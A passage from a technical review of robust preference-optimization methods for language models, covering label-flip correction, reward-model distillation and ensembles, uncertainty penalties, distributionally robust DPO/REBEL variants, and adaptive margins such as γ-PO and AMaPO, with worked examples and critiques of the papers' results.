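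The experiments on robust DPO and FA-DPO provide little evidence about near-ties, because both teams removed pairs with close scores before adding flips. On unfiltered data, FA-DPO's features could confuse near-ties with flipped labels. A small implicit reward gap may mean that annotators are likely to mislabel the pair, or that the two answers are equally good. If the flip model gives such a pair a flip rate of 0.5, training ignores the pair, so its loss doesn't narrow a gap that has become too wide.

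### Estimating the flip rate

In TRL, a software library for training language models, developers set the flip rate by hand. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, both conservative and robust DPO accept a value between 0 and 0.5, and the default for conservative DPO is 0, which gives plain DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the value by cross-validation, which means training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out pairs. Random flips in the held-out labels lower every model's measured accuracy but don't change the models' expected ranking, so cross-validation can still find a good value. That value isn't necessarily the true flip rate, because it also affects how strongly training changes the model.

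The budget K has the same problem. With 20% of labels flipped towards a chosen policy, Yang and colleagues selected K by comparing each trained policy with the clean policy, which a real defender could not do. The best choice for Trim-K was to remove nothing in eight of nine runs without a penalty, and to remove 32% of the pairs in eight of nine runs with one.

A developer can measure the rate more directly by collecting extra labels. Under the random-flip model, with many labels per pair, the recorded share favoring either response can't exceed 1 − ε. If the most one-sided pairs level off at 90%, ε is at most about 0.1, and it equals 0.1 if people are truly unanimous about some of them. A developer could also mix in pairs with known answers. Twenty wrong labels on 200 such pairs would suggest a rate of 10%, give or take about two points, though annotators may make fewer mistakes on easy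 test pairs than on the rest.

Asking the same person to label a pair twice helps separate mistakes from disagreement between people. If each person's preferences are stable and mistakes are independent, the two labels differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), or 18% when ε is 0.1, whether the pair is clear or close. Two different people would disagree about the close pair 49% of the time. But repeating the labels won't reveal some errors, because a person who has misunderstood the instructions will make the same mistake again.

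For robust DPO, overestimating the flip rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the clear pair has unlimited labels. If the true rate is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.05, the learned gap is 2.2 instead of 3.0. If the true rate is 0.05 and the developer assumes 0.1, the corrected probability is just above 1, and the gap grows without limit.

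## Guarding against wrong rewards and shifting preferences

Correcting flipped labels doesn't help when the labels are accurate but the reward gap is wrong. A reward model can misjudge an unfamiliar answer, or learn to favour long answers when later users do not. Some methods guard against these errors by training on several plausible reward models or by penalising uncertain scores. Others keep one set of scores and are designed to handle changes in the mix of prompts and preferences.

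### Distilling a reward model

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train a policy to match a reward model's gaps without generating new answers. They train the reward model on comparisons, score both answers in every pair, and then minimise

(u − (r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))².

This is reward distillation with REBEL's squared loss, a fixed data set and a fixed reference policy. The reward model does all its scoring before policy training, so it can be much larger than the policy.

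Reward scores are finite, so every pair has a finite target. Fisch and colleagues show that without such a target, DPO can produce a policy that puts nearly all its probability on answers that nobody has compared. This can happen when no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each answer's probability separately. A policy then minimises the DPO loss if it gives every rejected answer zero probability and every chosen answer some probability, however small.

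They also analyse a model that ignores word order. If "The plot is excellent" is preferred to "The plot is dull", DPO training makes "excellent excellent excellent excellent" more and more probable relative to the chosen sentence, because "excellent" most distinguishes the chosen sentence from the rejected one.

A finite target fixes the gap between two answers, but the probabilities of both answers can still fall together. As with REBEL, a perfect fit is guaranteed to give the exact solution of the reward objective only if the training pairs cover every possible answer. Ordinary data sets don't, so something else has to keep the probabilities from falling.

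### Training against the worst reward model

A single reward model may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues extend the method to a set S of plausible ones. The policy maximises its improvement over the reference under whichever reward model makes that improvement smallest:

max over π of min over r in S of {E_π[r(y)] − E_ref[r(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)}.

Subtracting the reference policy's average reward removes the effect of any constant added to one model's scores.

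To see which reward model is the worst case, take one model r and let π_r be its best policy. Replacing r(y) with β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z turns the expression in braces into

β KL(π_r, π_ref) + β KL(π_ref, π_r) − β KL(π_r, π_ref) = β KL(π_ref, π_r).

The worst case is therefore the reward model whose best policy is closest to the reference policy. For a single pair, the target is the plausible reward gap nearest to zero. If five reward models give gaps from 2.8 to 3.2 for the clear pair, the target is 2.8.

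The proof swaps the maximum and the minimum, which is valid only if S contains every weighted average of its members. Fisch and colleagues also state the result for a finite list, where it can fail. If one model gives a pair a gap of 3 and another gives it −3, the theorem gives one of those two gaps as the solution. But the objective is highest when the policy doesn't move, because any movement loses reward under one of the models. For the maritime law pair, whose five gaps run from −2 to 8, the theorem would give 1, but the objective is highest at 0.

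In practice they minimise a simpler loss:

(smallest distillation loss over the models in S) + γ KL(π_ref, π).

In each batch, the first term trains the policy towards the reward model it already matches best. The second term makes training more cautious. It is an average over the reference policy's answers, and it grows quickly if the policy makes any of them very unlikely. In the paper's measurements, this term reduced the fall in the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers. It has an effect even with one reward model, because it implicitly guards against all the reward models close to that one.

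Fisch and colleagues also add the same term to plain DPO. If we estimate the term from the training pairs and hold the chosen answer's probability fixed, the loss is smallest at u = log(β/γ − 1). With γ = β/21, the target is 3.0 for both the clear pair and the close pair.

### Testing pessimism with biased data

To test these methods, Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They treated its scores as the truth, using them to relabel the data and later to evaluate the policies. The longer summary won in 61% of the relabelled pairs. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying the share won by the longer summary from 20% to 80% across sets.

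When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, every method that used distillation beat DPO and IPO, and an ensemble of five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, distilling a single reward model gave the best results. DPO with only the KL term did no better than the distillation methods, which suggests that the reward model's estimates of the gap between responses mattered more than the caution added by the KL term.

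The ensemble's success depended on how its members were trained. Fisch and colleagues trained five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won in 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80% of pairs. So even when the training data favoured short summaries, some members had learned to favour long ones, and the policy mostly matched those members. This approach works if the developer knows which bias to vary. When the members were checkpoints from one reward model's training run, the ensemble did not help.

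Without an artificial bias, the methods performed about equally well. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, the ensemble policy won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting model, single-model distillation won 65.6% and DPO won 64.2%. In direct comparisons, the ensemble policy beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%, and single-model distillation tied with DPO at 48.2% each.

### Turning uncertainty into a margin

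Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, lower each answer's reward according to how uncertain it is. If s(y) is the standard deviation of an answer's scores across several reward models, they replace r(y) with r(y) − s(y), a lower confidence bound. Repeating the DPO derivation with this reward gives

L(u) = −log σ(u + s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)).

This has the same form as ODPO, but the margin is s(y⁻) − s(y⁺) instead of an offset based on preference strength. An uncertain chosen answer lowers the margin, and an uncertain rejected answer raises it.

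The table applies this loss to four pairs, each with a reward gap of 3.0. The last column gives the gap the policy would learn if many people labelled the pair and 95% of them preferred the first answer.

| Pair | s(y⁺) | s(y⁻) | Margin | Push at gap 0 | Gap learned from many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores reliable | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Both scores doubtful | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
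| Chosen answer doubtful | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| Rejected answer doubtful | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

The loss treats the second pair like the first because equal uncertainties cancel. In the last pair, uncertainty about the rejected answer makes the policy learn a wider gap than the reward model estimated. Being cautious about each answer's reward therefore doesn't guarantee caution about the gap between them. With one label per pair, the loss still has no finite minimum.

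Houliston and colleagues propose a multiplicative penalty to stop the cancellation, replacing r(y) with r(y)·exp(−s(y)/τ), where τ controls the penalty's strength. When both answers have the same uncertainty s, the loss becomes −log σ(exp(s/τ)·u), which is DPO with a larger β for uncertain pairs. If exp(s/τ) is 2, the gap learned from many labels falls from 3.0 to 1.5, but the gradient magnitude at a gap of zero doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. Training therefore starts faster on uncertain pairs and slows later.

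This version also depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which is arbitrary under the Bradley-Terry model. When the factor is one half, an uncertain answer with a reward of −2 moves up to −1, so the penalty improves its score. The term containing Z also no longer cancels when the two uncertainties differ, and Houliston and colleagues drop it by assuming that Z is close to 1.

They tested the methods on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), using Anthropic's dialogues and five small reward models. On 500 test prompts, the multiplicative penalty earned a higher average reward (0.056 to 0.099) than DPO (−0.001), while the subtractive penalty roughly tied with DPO (−0.015 to 0.021). The standard errors were about 0.011.

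But the same reward models supplied both the uncertainties and the final scores, and they ranked only 67% of test pairs correctly. For a question about curing cancer with herbs, they gave 0.65 to a human-preferred answer that warned against the idea and 3.1 to a policy's answer that recommended remedies including "Lampshade". The uncertainty was about the same for both answers, at 0.25 and 0.27, so it could not be used to detect that the second score was wrong.

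### How reliable are uncertainty estimates?

Better reward models give more useful estimates. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to measure reward uncertainty:

- The first trains several small scoring networks on top of one language model, and uses the spread of their scores.
- The second trains several low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights spread through the model's layers.
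- The third randomly switches off parts of a DPO-trained policy and measures how much its implicit rewards vary.
- The fourth uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the uncertainty in a single linear scoring layer.

The researchers trained reward models of up to 32 billion parameters on three preference data sets and tested them on RewardBench. When a model's confidence intervals for two answers don't overlap, their main score rises if the model ranks the answers correctly and falls if it doesn't. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but came behind the small scoring networks on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Starting from a model that had already learned to predict rewards gave the Bayesian layer and the small scoring networks a large advantage.

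For two representative models, the predicted preference probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. An error of 0.1 can still matter for a target gap. It could raise the close pair's probability from 0.60 to 0.70 and its gap from 0.4 to 0.85, or lower the clear pair's gap from 3.0 to 1.7. The average error of the confidence bounds was below 0.01, but that measure counts only frequencies outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would have zero error.

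*RewardUQ* also points out a practical problem with ensembles. Adding ten points to all of one reward model's scores leaves the gaps between them unchanged but increases the spread across the ensemble for every answer. The researchers therefore train each model to keep its scores centred near zero. A developer could also measure the spread of the gaps directly. For the maritime law pair, the gaps have a standard deviation of 3.8, so subtracting one standard deviation from the average gap of 3.0 leaves −0.8.

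None of these methods can detect an error that all the reward models share. If every annotator favoured long answers, the models may produce very similar reward gaps that are too wide. *RewardUQ* does not test whether better estimates lead to better policies, so its rankings are evidence only about reward models.

### Ambiguity sets

A different precaution is to keep the reward scores or labels and doubt the data distribution. An ambiguity set contains every distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of the training data. Training then minimises the highest average loss over the set:

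min over π of max over P in the set of E_P[L].

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies this to the DPO loss with two measures of distance. KLDPO uses the KL divergence, so the worst case can weight some training pairs more and others less. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another, so WDPO's ambiguity set can include altered examples that are not in the data.

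Suppose people who prefer short answers supply 10% of the training pairs but will make up half of the model's users. The KL divergence of the new mix from the old one is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51, so a smaller KL radius would exclude the new mix. If nobody in the training data prefers short answers, no finite KL radius can include a mix that contains such users.

The ambiguity set that covers this shift also contains many irrelevant shifts. For example, another 10% of the pairs might have wrong labels, and the same radius allows the worst-case distribution to give them half the total weight. If the policy has its highest losses on those mislabeled pairs, training will concentrate on them.

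#### Opposite weights in KLDPO and Dr. DPO

In practice, KLDPO gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(L/τ), where L is the pair's loss and τ is a temperature the developer chooses. Lower temperatures concentrate more weight on the pairs with the highest losses.

Dr. DPO does the reverse. Wu, Xie and colleagues designed it in 2024 for data with noisy labels, and its loss is

−τ log(average of exp(−L/τ)).

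Its gradient weights each pair in proportion to exp(−L/τ), so pairs that contradict the policy count for less. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) describe this constant (τ here) as a reliability parameter.

The table compares the methods on a data set of two pairs, with τ = 1. The gap is 3.0 on the first pair, where the policy matches the label, and −3.0 on the second, where it does not. The weights average 1, and the push is the weight times σ(−u).

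| Method | Weight at 3.0 | Weight at −3.0 | Push at 3.0 | Push at −3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| KLDPO | 0.09 | 1.91 | 0.004 | 1.81 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Dr. DPO's approach of giving the second label less weight is right if the label is a mistake, but KLDPO's approach of giving it more weight is right if it records the preference of a group that will be more common among later users. The loss is the same in both cases, so neither method can distinguish them. The developer has to decide whether bad labels or under-represented users are the bigger problem.

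#### The Wasserstein approximation

Searching over all possible altered examples would be impractical, so WDPO adds a penalty when a small change in the input would change the loss a lot. The penalty uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the text's embeddings, the vectors the model uses to represent tokens.

This makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in those vectors, but a small change in a vector need not resemble a change in what people prefer. A shift from users who like detail to users who like brevity could reverse many of the labels without changing the prompts or answers. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes in its survey that the cost of moving an example may not reflect similarity as people judge it.

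### DRO-REBEL's three updates

Sahu and Wells apply worst-case training to REBEL and call the resulting methods DRO-REBEL, for distributionally robust optimisation. Let ℓ be the squared difference between a pair's implicit and measured reward gaps. The three updates are:

- W-REBEL adds a penalty for sensitivity to the input: average ℓ + ρ·√(average of ‖∇ℓ‖²), where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the input and ρ is the radius. In their language-model runs, Sahu and Wells drop the square root and add ρ‖∇ℓ‖² to each pair's loss.
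- KL-REBEL weights each pair in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), as KLDPO does with the logistic loss.
- χ²-REBEL finds a threshold a, ignores pairs whose loss is below it, and weights the others in proportion to ℓ − a.

The χ² divergence penalizes extreme weights. With a batch of two pairs and a radius of 0.25, the larger loss can receive at most 75% of the weight.

In REBEL, these weights favor pairs with large reward gaps at the start of a round, when u is zero and ℓ is the square of the gap. The loss is then 9.00 for the clear pair and 0.16 for the close pair, so KL-REBEL gives the clear pair about 6,900 times the weight of the close pair with τ at 1, and 2.4 times with τ at 10. If the reward model mistakenly gives another pair a gap of 10, that pair starts with a loss of 100 and dominates the batch.

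DRO-REBEL can make some reward-model errors more influential. Sahu and Wells allow for noise in the measured gaps but assume that it averages zero for each pair, which excludes errors that consistently favor long answers. The methods mainly address a change in the mix of examples and give little protection against a reward model that is wrong in the same direction everywhere.

There is also a mistake in the formula for χ²-REBEL. To find the threshold, Sahu and Wells minimise

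a + √(2ρ · average of max(0, ℓ − a)²).

When ρ is below one half, lowering a always lowers this expression, so it has no minimum. With the paper's definition of the divergence, the factor should be 1 + ρ instead of 2ρ. The paper's program searches a finite list of candidates, so at a small radius it would return the lowest candidate, and the pairs' weights would depend on where the list ends. The paper leaves the radius values to its code, so its text doesn't show whether this affected the experiments.

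### What the faster rate means

Sahu and Wells prove two bounds on the squared error in the policy's weights when training uses n pairs instead of unlimited data. The first is proportional to √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of weights. The second is proportional to d/n and covers the Wasserstein and KL versions. With 100 times as much data, the first bound falls by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. For χ²-REBEL, they prove the slower rate and conjecture the faster one.

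The squared loss improves the constants in these bounds because its curvature is 2 at every gap. A proof can turn a small excess loss into a small error in the weights only if the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The logistic loss flattens at wide gaps, so bounds for DPO, like the one for robust DPO, worsen exponentially as the widest possible gap grows.

In the KL version, the weights reintroduce an exponential factor, exp(2K/λ), into the constant of the faster bound. Here K is the largest possible loss and λ is the lowest temperature the theory allows. If K is 9 and λ is 1, the factor is about 66 million. Squared losses also grow faster than logistic ones on badly ranked pairs. For a pair with a true gap of 3.0 and a learned gap of −3.0, the squared loss is 36 and the logistic loss is 3.05. So although robustness does not worsen the statistical rate, it can make the constant much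 larger.

The faster rate comes from a new proof technique that may also work for DPO. Sahu and Wells state in their introduction that the technique gives WDPO and KLDPO the same rate, but their later discussion treats this as a conjecture. They also identify a gap in the earlier proofs for WDPO and KLDPO, which take bounds that hold only for a fixed policy and apply them to a policy chosen using the data.

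All these results assume linear rewards, log-linear policies and training pairs that remain informative under every distribution in the ambiguity set. They describe how quickly training approaches the best worst-case policy. Whether that policy suits the next group of users depends on whether the ambiguity set resembles the change that occurs.

### Emotions, unseen objectives and dialogues

In the first experiment, Sahu and Wells trained GPT-2 on a reward made of 10% anger and 90% fear, as measured by an emotion classifier. They then changed the mixture at test time. DPO and REBEL scored well at the training mixture but lost reward as the mixture changed, while χ²-REBEL's reward stayed high across the whole range.

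When the reward is a weighted average, each policy's score changes in a straight line as the weights change. The line is flat if the policy's answers score equally for anger and fear. That is useful if the mixture may change, but the training data gives no evidence that later users will value anger more. The settings also did not equalize how far each method could move the policy. REBEL's step size was 0.01 and no reward gap could exceed 1, so 40 exact updates would have changed the odds between two answers by a factor of at most 1.5.

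The second experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 separate scores for qualities such as honesty and verbosity. Sahu and Wells trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures of these scores and tested it on five qualities, three of which were not used in training. The robust REBEL variants did best on those three. This shift is more realistic than the one between anger and fear, but the results come from 128 prompts and appear only as radar charts.

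For the third, they trained two Llama models on HelpSteer2 prompts, using ArmoRM to pick the best and worst of ten answers. They tested the policies on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues without training on them. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each policy had a positive implicit reward gap.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| WDPO | 73.5 | 74.2 |
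| KLDPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| W-REBEL | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| KL-REBEL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| χ²-REBEL | 77.3 | 78.0 |

Robust training improved both DPO and REBEL. KL weighting added 2.0 and 2.5 points to DPO, and 2.6 and 2.3 points to REBEL. The margins of error are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the order of the three robust REBEL variants is uncertain.

Sahu and Wells call these figures win rates, but they did not compare text that the policies wrote. A policy can win a pair even if training made both answers less likely. The results are evidence that the policies learned preferences that carry over to another data set, but only weak evidence that the policies write better answers.

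### The price of caution

Lowering a clear pair's target out of caution makes the policy less likely to write the better answer. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either answer and β is 1. If a developer halves the clear pair's target from 3.0 to 1.5, the policy writes the better answer 82% of the time instead of 95%.

| True gap | Objective with target 3.0 | Objective with target 1.5 | Effect of caution |
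|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.36 | 2.23 | −0.12 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.22 | +0.28 |
| −2.0 | −2.41 | −1.85 | +0.55 |

If the reward model is right, halving the target loses 0.12 after allowing for the lower KL penalty. If the answers are equally good, it gains 0.28. When these are the only two possibilities, halving the target is better on average if the reward model has more than about a 30% chance of being wrong. A developer who halves the target for every pair loses reward on the many pairs that the reward model judges correctly.

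Fisch and colleagues saw this drawback in their experiment when longer summaries won most of the training pairs. The bias then agreed with the reward model that scored the policies, and using a single reward model worked better than using the pessimistic ensemble. They warn that a set with too many reward models leaves the policy almost identical to the reference, because every change will be penalised by some model in the set. They advise using the smallest set that contains a reasonable approximation to the true reward.

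#### Choosing the radius

That advice is hard to follow because the developer doesn't know the true reward. The methods for shifting data have the same difficulty. In theory, the gradient penalty approximates the Wasserstein worst case when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Such a radius allows for sampling randomness, which more data reduces, but a difference between the annotators and the later users doesn't shrink as the developer collects more labels from the same annotators.

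KLDPO and KL-REBEL fix τ instead of setting a radius directly, so the radius changes during training. It is large when the losses differ widely, because the weights are then very uneven, and it shrinks as the losses become more similar and the weights even out. Multiplying all the reward scores by 10 multiplies REBEL's starting losses by 100, so a value of τ that suits one reward model can be far too low for another.

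Houliston and colleagues tested penalty strengths of 10, 30 and 50% of the average implicit reward and found that 30% worked best across all the test prompts. On the 50 prompts with the most uncertain answers, the best strength was 50% for the subtractive penalty and 10% for the multiplicative one. A strength chosen for average performance may therefore be wrong for the uncertain cases the penalty is meant for.

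A developer could choose the radius by holding out a whole group of comparisons, such as all those from one country or one kind of task, instead of a random sample. They could then train on the other groups with several radii and measure how much robustness improves results on the held-out group and worsens them on the training groups. The chosen radius would still suit only shifts that resemble the differences between those groups.

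## Margins that adapt to scores during training

Some methods give each pair its own margin or weight and recompute it during training from the gap between the policy's current scores for the two responses. Others take it from a reward model or a rating. Researchers disagree about what to do when a pair's gap is small or negative. Some regard the label as doubtful and reduce the pair's influence on training, while others assume that the policy hasn't learned the pair yet and increase it.

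### γ-PO gives wider gaps larger margins

In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) use smaller target margins for pairs with small gaps. When they used SimPO on Mistral-7B, they found that most training pairs had gaps near zero, and they worried that the policy would overfit to weak or conflicting labels. (This is a different team from the one that studied RPO.)

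Their method, γ-PO, can build on either DPO or SimPO. Write g for a pair's gap, which is u in the DPO version and SimPO's length-normalised v in the other. The loss for pair i is −log σ(gᵢ − γᵢ). Before each update, γ-PO chooses the margins γᵢ that minimise

average of −log σ(gᵢ − γᵢ) + τ KL(p, uniform),

where pᵢ is pair i's share of the total margin. The average margin stays fixed at γ₀, so raising one margin means lowering others. A larger margin adds little to the loss on a wide gap and much more on a narrow or negative one. The cheapest arrangement therefore gives the largest margins to the widest gaps. The KL term pulls the margins towards equality, and τ sets how strongly.

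Because a single batch may be unrepresentative, the calculation also includes recent gaps from earlier batches, for a total of 256 gaps. The policy update then treats the margins as constants. The procedure adds less than 1% to training time.

The table applies γ-PO to an invented batch of four pairs, with γ₀ and τ both set to 1. The close pair and the clear pair have their true gaps.

| Pair | Gap | γ-PO margin | Push, no margin | Push, fixed margin of 1 | Push, γ-PO |
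|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misranked pair | −3.0 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Close pair | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Clear pair | 3.0 | 1.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Well-learned pair | 3.6 | 1.35 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

γ-PO shifts some of the push from narrow gaps to wide ones, but the close pair's push is still four times the clear pair's. The margins are always positive, so γ-PO pushes every pair harder than a loss with no margin would. It eases off only in comparison with a fixed margin.

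In practice the margins may differ very little. At the minimum, γᵢ is proportional to exp(−γ₀σ(γᵢ − gᵢ)/τ), so the largest margin is at most exp(γ₀/τ) times the smallest. Sun and colleagues list γ₀ = 0.4 and τ = 10 for Llama 3, which makes the largest margin at most 4% greater than the smallest. If they list γ₀ as a fraction of β, as SimPO's code does, the limit is 49%. They confirm that most margins stay near γ₀.

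#### The link to label smoothing

Sun and colleagues describe γ-PO as dynamic label smoothing, meaning that it softens the labels of ambiguous pairs more than those of clear ones. They compare it with the loss (1 − ε)L(g) + εL(−g), with the fixed margin γ₀ inside each term. They call this robust DPO, but it has the form of conservative DPO. Setting the two losses equal gives approximately

ε = (γᵢ − γ₀)(1 − σ(g − γ₀)) / [log(1 + e^(g+γ₀)) − log(1 + e^(γ₀−g))].

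The γ-PO paper concludes that smaller gaps lead to a larger ε. That would be true if γᵢ − γ₀ were a positive constant, but γ-PO gives small gaps margins below γ₀, so the difference is negative. For the close pair in the example, with τ raised to 10, the formula gives an ε of about −0.02, which is the reverse of smoothing.

The label-smoothing interpretation works better if we match the two losses' gradients instead of their values. A smaller margin reduces the gradient, as smoothing does, and the close pair's ε becomes about 0.003. γ-PO therefore smooths the labels of ambiguous pairs, but the published theorem doesn't show this, and the effect is small at this setting.

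#### Results with clean and flipped labels

Sun and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models. Each model wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and the researchers kept the two that the reward model ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. The table shows the average of three scores: AlpacaEval 2 with and without the length correction, and Arena-Hard. It includes the method from *β-DPO* (2024), which changes β from batch to batch.

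| Model | DPO | β-DPO | γ-PO on DPO | SimPO | γ-PO on SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 42.9 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.9 | 20.5 | 21.0 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.6 | 65.0 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 41.6 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 46.0 |

γ-PO improved both DPO and SimPO on every model, and Sun and colleagues put its average improvement at 4.4%. Some of this may come from tuning. For Mistral they used an average margin of 0.15, while the lowest margin they list in their search for plain SimPO is 0.3. For Gemma they used the value of τ at which the benchmark scores peaked.

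They also flipped labels at random in Mistral's training data. The smoothed version of SimPO in this table uses the conservative loss.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| SimPO, smoothed labels | 27.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 |
| SimPO with β-DPO's changes | 27.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| SimPO with γ-PO | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 |

γ-PO has the highest average in every column, but it loses 4.3 points as the flip rate rises to 20%, while plain SimPO loses 3.8. So γ-PO gave better scores at each noise level without making training less sensitive to flips.

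### AMaPO pushes harder on pairs below average

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue for the opposite treatment, saying that existing margins waste large updates on pairs the policy already ranks correctly and give misranked pairs updates that are too small. Their ideal margin would be large until a pair reached a suitable gap and zero afterwards. The suitable gap is unknown, so AMaPO uses the average gap of the current batch.

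AMaPO starts from SimPO's gap v. If μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of v in the batch, the method first calculates

a = max(0, μ(μ − v)/s).

The fraction (μ − v)/s is a Z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the pair falls below the average. The margin is βe^a if a is positive and zero otherwise, and the loss is −log σ(v − margin). As in γ-PO, the update treats the margin as a constant.

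The next table applies this to the same four gaps, which have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.6. Here β is 3, the value Deng and colleagues used for Llama 3.

| Pair | Gap | AMaPO margin | Push, fixed margin of 1 | Push, AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misranked pair | −3.0 | 13.9 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Close pair | 0.4 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Clear pair | 3.0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Well-learned pair | 3.6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

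AMaPO gives the misranked pair a very large margin, but this barely changes the pair's gradient weight because the logistic loss caps that weight at 1. The effect is much larger on the close pair, which the policy already ranks correctly. The threshold is the batch average rather than zero, so some correctly ranked pairs will nearly always fall below it and receive almost the full weight.

The exponential also creates a jump at the threshold. A pair just above the average has no margin and a push of 0.27, while a pair just below it has a margin of 3 and a push of 0.88. If the batch average is negative, the formula instead gives margins only to pairs above the average. This could happen early in training because, without a reference policy, the gaps don't start at zero.

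#### Results and ablations

Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Mistral models on UltraFeedback prompts, starting from both base models with basic instruction training and finished instruct models. RM-Bench measures how often a model ranks the better of two answers first, including when the better answer has the less appealing style. The table also includes α-DPO, another SimPO variant with adaptive margins, from *AlphaDPO* (2024). AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

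| Test and starting model | DPO | SimPO | α-DPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 26.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 46.6 | 46.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 17.2 | 24.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 34.2 | 34.5 |
| RM-Bench, Llama-3-8B base | 54.6 | 56.9 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| RM-Bench, Llama-3-8B instruct | 53.4 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 56.5 |
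| RM-Bench, Mistral-7B base | 55.8 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| RM-Bench, Mistral-7B instruct | 53.2 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 55.5 |

AMaPO beats SimPO in every row, by 1.4 to 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.6 to 1.7 on RM-Bench. Its largest lead, on the Llama base model, shrinks to 1.1 points without the length correction. AMaPO's answers on that model were about 11% shorter than SimPO's.

The ablations on Llama 3 give mixed support to the design. On the base model, removing any part of the margin formula lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score. On the instruct model, AMaPO scored 46.1 on the same benchmark, but it scored 47.1 without the exponential and 48.6 when pairs above the average also had a margin, though the latter change lowered the MT-bench score from 7.2 to 6.7. Deng and colleagues conclude that all the parts are essential, but the instruct model's AlpacaEval 2 results contradict this.

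The batch size also matters because it affects AMaPO's estimate of the average gap. With batches of 16, 32 and 64, the base model scored 27.9, 26.4 and 22.1 on AlpacaEval 2. At 64, AMaPO's lead over SimPO almost disappeared, although accuracy on RM-Bench's hard cases rose slightly.

AMaPO also scored below SimPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, in all four settings. Deng and colleagues suggest that continuing to widen the gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly may help it write solutions as well as recognise them.

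### Varying β, the margin or the weight

β-DPO changes the temperature β. If ḡ is the batch's average gap before multiplication by β, the batch uses

β(1 + k(ḡ − h₀)),

where k and h₀ are constants. Batches with wide gaps have a higher β, which keeps the policy closer to the reference, and batches with narrow gaps have a lower one. The method also samples from each batch and favours pairs whose gaps are near h₀, so it often leaves out both very easy pairs and badly misranked ones.

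Rho points out in *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) that using one β for a batch of easy and hard pairs is a compromise, and that β-DPO's formula can make β negative, which would make training favour the rejected answers. In Sun and colleagues' tests, β-DPO beat DPO by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

α-DPO changes the margin. Its starting point is a theorem that SimPO is DPO with a uniform reference distribution, apart from the constant margin. To this constant, α-DPO adds α times the pair's implicit reward gap u, standardised across the training set. Wider gaps therefore have larger margins, as in γ-PO. With α at 0.1, a pair two standard deviations above the average has an extra margin of 0.2. In Deng and colleagues' tests, α-DPO scored 1.9 points above SimPO on the Llama instruct model but 4.3 points below it on the Mistral base model.

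#### Margin-Adaptive DPO

Margin-Adaptive DPO (MADPO) changes the weight of each pair and takes its evidence from a separate reward model. Let h be the reward model's gap in favour of the recorded choice, which is negative if the model disagrees with the label. The loss is −w log σ(u), with

w = σ(c·h)/σ(h).

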